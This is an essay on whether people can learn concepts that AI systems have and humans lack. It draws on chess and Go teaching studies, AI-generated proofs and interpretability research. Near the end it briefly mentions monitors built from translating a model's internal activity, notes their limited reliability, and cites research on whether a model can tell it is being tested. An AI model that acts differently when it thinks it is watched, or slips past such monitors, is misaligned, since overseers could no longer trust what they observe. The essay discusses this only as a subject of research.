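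If 40 variables interacted with no pattern at all, no plan would help her. She would need a table of about a trillion verdicts, which would take her nearly nine lifetimes to read. A machine could easily store the table, but it would have had to memorise most of the verdicts because it could not work them out from the others, and so it would have no explanation of them to teach her.

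## Alien concepts and what each view predicts about them

A machine that has only memorised its verdicts has no concept for the biologist to learn. The harder case is a machine that has one and cannot get it across to her. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this case with sets. Let C_M be the machine's concepts and C_H the concepts people have. The difference, C_M ∖ C_H, contains the machine's concepts that people lack. Inside it is a possibly empty set of alien concepts, C_A, which matter to the machine's computation and which people could not come to understand through any explanation:

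C_A ⊂ C_M ∖ C_H.

An alien concept has to be one that people cannot learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe alien concepts as untranslatable into human ones, but that description is too broad. If Carey is right about children, a child learns "natural number" even though she cannot translate it into the concepts she had before.

### Unfamiliar, costly or closed

Many of the machine concepts that people don't have are merely unfamiliar. *Position* (2025), a paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, argues that people will need new words for them. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes an experiment that inspired this work. The researchers added a made-up word to a small language model and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, until using the word to request an answer produced a single terse sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms, it suggested "lack". This looked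 like a mistake, so they tested it by asking for a tiramisu recipe as "a lack answer", and got little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word "lack" also worked to some extent on a different model. English speakers don't use the word this way, but anyone can learn its effect on the model in a minute.

Other concepts might be learnable only with great effort. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) imagine a pattern inside a language model that tracks how clause depth, word position, punctuation and text length vary together. No grammatical category matches this pattern. A linguist could work out the relation from enough examples, though it might take years.

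A person could never understand a closed concept, however long they worked at it, and nobody has produced a clear example of one. Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representation" for any distinction that a model uses and that no existing human concept fits. The term covers concepts that are unfamiliar or take great effort to learn, as well as closed ones. The researchers say they do not aim to declare such things permanently unknowable.

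Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that models could contain distinctions people have no words for. As with the possible rules for sorting samples, there are far more ways to divide a network's internal states into two groups than anyone could describe. But nearly all these divisions are arbitrary and play no part in what the network does. The researchers accept this, and leave it to experiments to show whether trained models use any that people cannot interpret.

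Their most useful point is that researchers can locate a concept without knowing what it represents. They might find a pattern that recurs in many contexts, strengthen or suppress it, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. The biologist could therefore be sure that her learner had a particular concept, and that it affected the learner's behaviour, long before she understood it.

### Explanatory optimism

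Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture that, if true, would leave few or no alien concepts. It concerns any intelligence with "implicit explanatory knowledge", such as a network whose inner workings amount to an unwritten explanation. The Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that if such an intelligence falls within some "explanatory complexity class", people can understand everything important for its behaviour. The Weak Principle is the same claim about most of its important behaviour. Both principles are about what people can understand with enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory.

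The idea, which comes from Deutsch, is that some intelligences might be able to explain any other intelligence of the same class, just as a universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that they "provide no arguments for the truth" of the conjecture. They argue only that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the causal steps inside it, cannot succeed unless at least the weak version is true. Even if they are right, a field's need for a claim is not evidence for it.

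The weak version would also do little to reassure the biologist. Even if she understood the concepts behind 95 per cent of her learner's verdicts, the other 5 per cent might contain everything that doctors did not already know.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the explanatory complexity class for others to define. In computer science, a complexity class groups problems by the resources needed to solve them. An explanatory class would have to group intelligences by what it takes to understand them. Its definition could not refer to people, or the principle would only mean that people can understand whatever people can understand. Researchers would also need a way to tell whether the learner belonged to the class before anyone had explained the learner. And somebody would have to prove that one member of the class can turn any other member's explanation into one it understands. Turing proved something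 similar for imitation, but a clerk can imitate a machine without understanding it, so this proof would need an exact definition of understanding.

The closest existing candidate is probably the "interpretability class" that Rao (2025) defines in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. It contains every function that some program of at most k bits can compute, where k represents how much complexity people can handle. This definition is exact enough to support proofs. For instance, an explanation simpler than the model must disagree with the model on some input, since otherwise the explanation would be a shorter program for the same function.

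However, there is no general method for finding the shortest program, so researchers often could not tell whether a network belonged to the class. Length is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a file does not obviously make it clearer. Finally, choosing k requires deciding in advance where human understanding stops, which is the question the class was meant to help answer.

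Ayonrinde and Jaburi do expect the length of a good explanation to grow more slowly than the number of parameters in the network, but this limit is weaker than it sounds. For a network with a trillion parameters, the biologist, reading 50 bits a second, would need less than six hours to read an explanation whose length in bits was the square root of that number. An explanation whose length was the number of parameters to the power 0.9 would also meet the limit, but she would need about 40 years without sleep to read it.

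### Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensible machines

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that explanatory optimism is false for sufficiently advanced machines. He claims that some of a machine's decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, which he calls unexplainability. He also claims that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation, which he calls incomprehensibility.

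These standards are very demanding. Newton's theory of gravity is not completely accurate, but people who learn it understand a great deal about the planets. Even if Yampolskiy is right about both claims, the biologist could still learn every important concept her learner has.

His main example is a network that decides mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. Reporting all hundred facts and their weights would be useless to the applicant, but reporting only the two most important would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the decision.

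Sometimes the other facts could not have changed the decision. Suppose the network adds up points and approves anyone with a total above zero. An applicant's debts and missed payments take 60 points off her total, and each of the other 98 facts can add at most half a point. Her total cannot be higher than −11, so it is completely accurate to say that her debts and missed payments were enough to get her rejected. The decision on a borderline applicant might need a much longer explanation. Rao proves more generally that an explanation of how a model behaves in one region can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model.

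Yampolskiy also compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing any information, and points out that no method can shorten every file. The comparison shows only that some possible decisions have no short explanation. A learner that predicts illness in new patients has probably found a regularity that makes a shorter explanation possible. Yampolskiy replies that a machine limited to explainable decisions would sometimes have to pass over better ones. This could be a real drawback, but he gives no example of a better decision that nobody could explain.

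In another argument, Yampolskiy predicts that people will never understand a concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored higher. But an IQ score compares a person with other people and does not measure how hard a concept is. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, a score that about one person in 10^23 would reach. No test could establish what such a person could understand, let alone show that nobody else could understand it with a good teacher and a computer.

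He also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given system. He argues that if decisions are like statements and explanations are like proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a complete record of a network's calculation formally proves that the input leads to the output, so every decision the network makes has a proof of a kind. This record seldom helps people understand the decision, but that is a different problem from having no proof, which is what Gödel's theorem is about.

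Yampolskiy's best-known argument is based on the number of states a mind can be in. He first gave it in 2014, in *The Universe of Minds*, and repeats it in the later paper. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more. He uses the pigeonhole principle to conclude that people can never fully understand those minds. Under this principle, if there are more pigeons than holes, some pigeons must share a hole.

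The principle does show that a person cannot keep an exact record of the whole machine in her head. She would need a different mental state for each state of the machine, and she has too few, so two different machine states would look the same to her. But understanding rarely requires such a record. A counter that adds one every second and shows the total on a display with enough digits has more possible states than a human brain, and a child can still understand what it does. Yampolskiy's own 2014 paper gives a looser test, by which one mind understands another's function if it can accurately predict the other's output, and the child can predict the counter's.

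The argument therefore shows only that nobody can hold all of a much larger mind in memory. A concept is a small part of a mind, and the learner's concept might sort millions of the learner's internal states into just a few groups. If a single concept were too large for a human brain, the biologist could write it down, since paper also adds to the number of available states.

Yampolskiy compares people with simple machines that cannot solve the problems more powerful ones can. He writes that people will fail to understand some explanations in practice because they are not in the same class as a superintelligence, "even if theoretically, given infinite time, they are". He therefore concedes Deutsch's main point, since the limit he describes is a soft one, though very severe.

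### What each view predicts

These views are easier to compare by their predictions about what happens when someone tries to teach the biologist her learner's concept. Suppose she regularly sorts samples she has not seen before, and her teacher records her score.

| View | With more time and teaching | With better tools or a new explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Her scores level off below the learner's | They stay level | A later rise to the learner's level |
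| Universality | Her scores keep improving, perhaps with long pauses | Any pause eventually ends | A plateau that nothing can end |
| Soft limit | Each improvement takes more work than the last | Improvements take less work | Improvements that never get harder, or a plateau that nothing can end |

The closure row applies only to a concept that people cannot understand. Neither McGinn nor Chomsky has identified a machine's concept as one of these, so the biologist's success would do little to undermine mysterianism. Deutsch's claim is easier to refute in principle, because a single permanent plateau would disprove it. But nobody can observe that a plateau is permanent, so he can always say that the right explanation has not been found yet.

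Universality and a soft limit are also compatible. Deutsch never claimed that learning would stay easy, and someone who believes in soft limits can agree that it never reaches a point where further progress is impossible. The trial is therefore better for testing closure than for distinguishing universality from a soft limit.

Even closure and a soft limit could look the same for years. Suppose the biologist would score 50 per cent by guessing, and the highest possible score is 95. She halves the gap between her score and 95 in her first year, and each further halving takes twice as long as the one before. After seven years she scores about 89 per cent, and over the next eight she gains roughly a third of a percentage point a year, reaching about 92. Her teacher would need to test her on more than 30,000 samples each year to distinguish this from no progress.

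A quicker test would be to change the teaching and see whether her scores improve. A new diagram, a better order of lessons or a computer model should help if her limit is soft, but make no lasting difference if it is hard.

### How a trial could mislead

If the biologist fails, the explanation may be at fault. Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, reports trials in which people learned simple two-player games with the help of a machine-learned theory. The theory helped when its complexity fell within certain bounds, which Ai calls a cognitive window. When it fell outside them, people did worse than those who had learned without help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) proposes that a theory does harm when learning it means searching through more possibilities than working memory can handle. A teacher might avoid this by breaking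 the theory into lessons, so such a failure would not show closure.

Ending training too early can also mislead experimenters. Those who taught capuchins about "same" and "different" would have underestimated what one monkey, Roberta, could learn if they had ended her training when they ended the others'.

Success can mislead too, if researchers only try to teach concepts that look teachable. Pierucci and colleagues argue that interpretability already has this bias. Most methods start with something people can name, such as deception, and look for a matching pattern in the network. This would help explain why networks seem to be full of human concepts. To avoid the bias, researchers could choose concepts by how much the machine's performance drops without them, before anyone has tried to interpret them, and then publish every failure.

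*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility that some discoveries will rest on mathematics that AI systems can communicate to each other but not to people. If the biologist failed to learn the concept, researchers could look for this by giving the same lessons to a second machine that lacks it. If the machine failed too, the lessons were probably bad. If it succeeded, the lessons contained what it needed, and a mysterian would have a much better case, though the biologist might still need more time or lessons better suited to people.

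Her saying that she understands would be weak evidence that she does. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they know how bicycles and zips work until someone asks for a detailed explanation. The paper describes a similar result for AI, in which people who had read explanations of a system felt that they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding, but those people may not have understood more.

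*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows how small the real benefit of explanations can be. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. Those who saw only the answers judged 54 per cent of them correctly. Those who also read an explanation arguing for each answer judged 58 per cent correctly, but they accepted two-thirds of the answers as right. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative, which is slightly harsh, since the readers did a little better and each group had only 25 people. But the readers' sense of what had helped them was unreliable, since they found explanations written afterwards by a different model more helpful for seeing how the first model had reached an answer than that model's own working.

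### Measuring understanding

A better measure is whether teaching improves what people can do. In the 1980s the computer scientist Donald Michie called a system's learning "ultra-strong" if the system could teach people to perform better than they would by studying the examples alone. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, measure this with two similar groups of people. One group studies examples (E), the other studies the machine's explanation, M(E), and both then face new cases. The effect of the explanation is

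E_ex = τ_ex − τ_h,

where τ_ex is the average score of the group that studied the explanation and τ_h that of the group that studied the examples. If the averages are 80 and 70 per cent, the effect is 10 points. A score of 80 on its own would be much less informative, because people might have reached it without the machine.

The new cases should differ from the old ones on the surface. Ai and colleagues taught people to find faults in electrical circuits by choosing the test that would rule out the most possibilities, then tested them on blocked water pipes and on searching an ordered list, where the same strategy works. They found that people given explanations that AI judges had rated highly did no better than people who taught themselves, so an AI judge's approval can't replace testing people.

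The biologist might sort new samples correctly by eye and still lack the concept, so she should also be able to predict how the learner will sort them, including its mistakes and what it would do if a sample were different.

The most revealing samples are those for which the new concept and the nearest familiar one lead to different predictions. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a pattern that responds to a broken promise, a surprising cadence in music and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "An expectation that turns out wrong" roughly fits all three. Someone who had learned only this approximation would predict the model well until she met a surprise that the pattern didn't respond to. Researchers could also strengthen the pattern inside the model and ask her to predict what would change.

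Finally, the biologist could explain the concept to a colleague who has never used the learner, and a third person could test the colleague on new samples. A knack for sorting by eye would be hard to pass on in words, but a memorised procedure would be easy, so the tester should also ask why a sample belongs in its group and what would move it to another. If the colleague can answer, the concept is not alien. If he cannot, the biologist may have explained it badly, and somebody else should try explaining it before anyone concludes that humans cannot understand it.

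## Evidence from people learning from more capable machines

Nobody has run the biologist's trial in full, but researchers have tried something close to it in chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

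### Teaching chess champions

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that follows those moves several turns ahead. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play the search selected with worse lines it had rejected. They assumed that if there was a reason for the selection, some feature of the network's internal state should be more strongly present along the selected line.

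They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v. Multiplying v entry by entry with the network's internal state z and adding up the results gives a number, v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. They looked for a v for which v · z was higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, they looked for one that made it lower. Many lists could meet these conditions, so to keep anything irrelevant out of the concept, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most entries zero.

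To decide where in the network to look, the researchers fed it positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In two of the later layers, the internal states from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than those from grandmasters' games, so those layers seemed the most likely place to find something new.

The first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn. For each candidate, the researchers collected positions in which it applied and used them to train a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know the concept. If those positions helped the student no more than random ones did, they discarded the candidate. The second filter kept only novel concepts, meaning those that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than patterns from human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues,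 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the first filter removed 97.6 per cent of candidates and the second removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both.

In one position illustrating a surviving concept, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to White's back row and regroups on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, yet it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers found such concepts hard to name without oversimplifying, and their best description of this one was roughly "manoeuvres that span the board".

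Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on a few of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The four players' scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44.

Each player saw only a dozen or so puzzles at each stage, so the fourth player's gain amounts to about one extra correct answer. If the lessons had made no difference, each player would have been about as likely to get worse as to get better, and all four would have improved by chance about one time in sixteen. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary.

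The missing control group is a bigger problem. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have improved with practice, and a player who starts at zero cannot do worse. Instead of learning the concepts, they may simply have learned to distrust obvious moves after seeing several solutions in which the obvious move was wrong. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have shown how much of the gain came from this distrust. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they followed AlphaZero's plans, but nobody asked them to teach a concept to another player or to predict where AlphaZero would go wrong.

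The filter also limits what the study can show about closure. It discarded 97.6 per cent of AlphaZero's candidate concepts, but this doesn't show that they are beyond people, because many may not have represented anything and the student that failed to learn them was a network. If an important concept was very hard to teach, however, the filter would have removed it before any grandmaster saw it. Both universality and a soft limit predict that the players would improve, and no mysterian had said that these particular concepts were closed.

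Another chess study helps with the question, raised by Chomsky's idea of a science-forming faculty, of whether learners built very differently from people would arrive at the same ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the trained network, although its training included no human games. So at least some of the concepts that human players agree on seem to come from the game rather than from anything peculiar to human minds.

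The agreement may not extend to every layer of a network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". Another possibility is that the deeper layers have already used the information about the centre and keep only what is needed to choose a move.

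### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from machines for longer, and in much greater numbers. In 2016 another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated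 with better play.

Some of this improvement came from copying. A player can memorise an opening that a program recommends, and another program will rate it highly whether or not she knows why it works. Henrik Karlsson, in an essay about the research, reports an estimate that players could have memorised the moves behind about 40 per cent of the improvement. The other 60 per cent came from moves that differed from what the program would have played. Players cannot have copied those, so they must have learned something more general. They may have come to understand why the programs' moves work. They may also have become more willing to try moves that their teachers had told them never to play, which would help without requiring much understanding.

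Still, Go has a long record of play from before the teaching began, which the chess study lacks. Someone who had looked at decades of professional play in 2015 could reasonably have thought that the best players were near the human limit. Those players improved once they had a better teacher, as we would expect if the limit was soft, and as Deutsch would also expect.

People are still much weaker than the programs, as a mysterian could point out, but this gap does not show how many concepts people are missing. A program also examines thousands of positions before each move, so a person who had all its concepts would still lose to it.

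### Checking a proof and grasping it

The difference between copying and understanding is much clearer in mathematics, because someone can check every step of an argument and still not understand it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls starting graduate school in 1985. His adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad proving the switching lemma, an important result. Fortnow spent many hours on it until he felt that he had checked the whole proof. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind them. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He says he only really understood the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

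De Toffoli and Duede point out that mathematicians' proofs often have gaps, contain small mistakes, and depend on what readers already know. A computer-checked proof in Lean, by contrast, includes everything the checker needs, but it gives a reader little help in finding the few steps that matter among millions.

People do have to understand the statement of the theorem. Bill Gasarch explains in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that if somebody translates a theorem into Lean wrongly, the computer will verify a proof of something else.

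STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, now requires every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work to show that they understand it. The 2027 programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Even so, the public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as each of the previous two conferences received.

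The video rule is sensible, because an author who has only checked the steps will struggle to explain why the argument works. But an author can rehearse a script written by someone else or by an AI system. A live discussion would be a stronger test, since Fortnow checked for many hours without noticing that anything was missing, and one question from Sipser exposed it.

### The AI proofs of 2026

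The clearest and earliest case of people understanding an AI's mathematics concerns a problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Improving an argument is very good evidence of understanding it, since someone who had only checked the steps would not know which ones to change.

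That was a single result, so specialists could all focus on it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far, and that the race to understand them had just started.

One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. A unique game is a colouring puzzle. Each point gets one colour from a fixed list, and each link between two points has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, one can find it easily by trying each colour for a starting point and following the links. Khot conjectured that distinguishing puzzles where the best colouring obeys nearly all the rules from puzzles where it obeys at most a few is as hard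 as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. On the day of the release, she sent her husband, Aaronson, her first impressions. She had three complaints about the proof, each about a different obstacle.

The first was that the paper was so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without help from AI. To get a reasonable statement of what one central component was supposed to do, she asked OpenAI's model Astra, which assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

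The second was that it cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used, even though known impossibility results seemed to rule it out.

The third obstacle was mathematical. Proofs in this area often represent each colour by a long string of bits, using a code that lets someone test the string by reading only a few bits. Specialists have several standard codes for this, but the AI proof uses a new one with a recursive construction, which Moshkovitz called "some alien craziness".

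The new code is the only candidate for an alien concept, and a weak one. By the end of the first day, Moshkovitz could say what kind of object it was, what it was for and which familiar codes it differed from. She also suspected that there might be a proof using a more natural code, which would mean that the strangeness comes from this proof rather than from the theorem.

The bad writing was easier to deal with. Fortnow asked Anthropic's model Claude for a better account of the proof and had one within two weeks of the release. A clearer text makes a proof easier to learn but does not show that anyone has learned it. Gasarch predicts on the blog Computational Complexity that people will read the proofs, understand them and write enlightening versions, and that all of this will take time.

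Past experience supports him. Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, one of the central results in his field, even though he had seen the people who proved it give talks about it. Irit Dinur later found a simpler proof. His own new proof of the switching lemma also gave him an understanding that hours of checking had not. We should expect this if human limits are soft, since a new explanation brought within reach what effort alone had not. But when Fortnow gave up on the original PCP proof, he could trust that the people who wrote it understood it, whereas an AI proof may become public before anyone understands it.

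### What people know about the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he released on 20 November, falls between these cases. He can describe its strategy but says he has not mastered much of the mathematics around it. This is roughly the reverse of Fortnow's position as a student, when he had the steps without the idea.

The strategy comes from Sergei Stepanov, who used it in the 1960s on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Suppose an equation has N solutions in some finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero at every solution, and made each of those zeros repeat m times, as x = 2 repeats three times in (x − 2)³. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. Therefore

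mN ≤ D, and so N ≤ D/m.

The more often the zeros repeat for a given degree, the tighter the bound on the number of solutions.

Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so for a long time nobody could apply the method to the ordinary primes. The new proof instead uses a long chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which serves roughly the same purpose as one more repeat. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for numbers up to X, or about 1,000 for numbers up to a million.

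A specialist can learn something from this outline, but it does not explain why each link works or why the whole chain gives a bound as tight as the hypothesis requires. A few days after the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

Much of the difficulty is the proof's length. Someone who read its 60,000 pages at 20 pages a day would need more than eight years. However, this is only the first proof anyone found, and a much shorter one may exist. Landymore reports that Alpöge himself bets that most of Claude's proof will turn out to be unnecessary. Another mathematician has released his own proof of less than 1,000 pages, which he had worked on for more than ten years. If it is correct, people may understand why the hypothesis is true without learning anything from Claude's argument.

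There is some evidence that the proof contains no radically new concepts. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* maps the fields of mathematics that the proof's steps come from. Zador writes that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in it, and compares Claude's approach to that of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further than a person could. If that is right, specialists already have most of the concepts they need, and the difficulty lies in how many there are and how they fit together. But the map itself is weak support for this. Zador, who is not a mathematician, produced it by automatic analysis, and a program that sorts steps into existing fields will assign a new idea to one of them whether or not it belongs there.

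On 1 December, eleven days after the proof's release, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne explain it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had argued before the proof appeared that his profession should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding each one's "right proof rather than its first proof".

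How long people will take to digest the proof is uncertain. Aaronson estimates years, but forecasts about AI and mathematics have a poor record. Five weeks before the proof appeared, Tao suggested that people and AI systems might make further progress on the Riemann Hypothesis around 2050. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner the night before whether an AI proof was still several years away, and replying that nobody should be sure of such things any more. Digesting the proof could take months instead of years, because AI systems that find long proofs can also help people simplify them.

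The Riemann and Unique Games proofs are still too new to be evidence for or against closure. A mysterian could cite them as evidence if specialists spent decades with good rewritten versions and patient AI teachers, and could confirm every part but still not say why either theorem was true. So far specialists have found bad writing, great length and one strange code, and they have already made some progress with the writing and the code.

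### Reading concepts inside the machine

A machine that produces a proof has at least written it down, but most of what a network has learned exists only as patterns of numbers. Researchers have to find it there before anyone can try to learn it.

Hewitt and his colleagues argue for new words that let people and machines refer to the same thing in many situations. A word with too much detail will apply to almost nothing, while one that is too general will convey very little. In their position paper, they taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied.

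These demonstrations show that a new word can work, but in both cases the researchers chose the meaning themselves and taught it to the machine. The biologist needs a word for something that the machine already has and people don't. The chess study comes closer to that, but it used examples instead of words. Schut and colleagues say that they could rely on the champions' ability to recognise a pattern from examples, but that other fields may need new language. Few fields have people who have spent their whole lives practising on such examples. People would also have to learn to apply a new word before it was much use, and they would probably learn from examples.

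Many interpretability researchers once hoped to go beyond listing a network's concepts and give a complete account of how it produces its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from this goal, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations on its models in use, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

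Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes turning to problems where researchers can test whether their methods work on today's models. One example that influenced him was Anthropic's research on whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Researchers can look for the pattern inside the model that tracks this and study what it does without explaining the rest of the network.

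Two leading teams have given up on fully explaining networks, but this gives the mysterians little support. The teams' goal was much larger than anything in the biologist's trial. A complete account of a network would include every regularity it uses, many of them trivial. People have no complete account of a cell or of the English language either, and nobody infers from this that particular facts about cells are closed to human minds. The teams were also judging what would be useful soon, and a decision about the next 18 months is very little evidence of what people could understand in a century.

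The difficulty seems to come more from cost and immature methods than from closure. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) discuss the limits of one popular technique, which rewrites a network's internal state as a combination of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. The network performs worse when researchers replace its internal state with the rewritten version, so the dictionary has missed something that matters. Large dictionaries are also expensive to build, and there is no agreed theory of what the basic parts of a network's computation should be. The missing part could contain concepts that no person can learn, but it could equally contain ordinary concepts stored in a form the technique cannot detect, so it supports neither side until someone can identify what is in it.

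With better methods, researchers are making progress in translating a network's internal activity into text, though they had not been making progress toward explaining it completely. People who believe in soft limits should expect this progress, which would be a little surprising if the obstacle had been the human mind all along. But a system that describes this activity in English can only produce English, so if the network has a concept with no English equivalent, the translation will give the nearest familiar idea without indicating that it is an approximation. Translations could therefore become more fluent while leaving out the concepts that the dispute is about.

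Researchers could look for such gaps where people who rely on a translation repeatedly mispredict what the model will do. They could then collect examples of those cases, as Schut and her colleagues did with chess positions, and test whether studying them teaches people what the translation left out.
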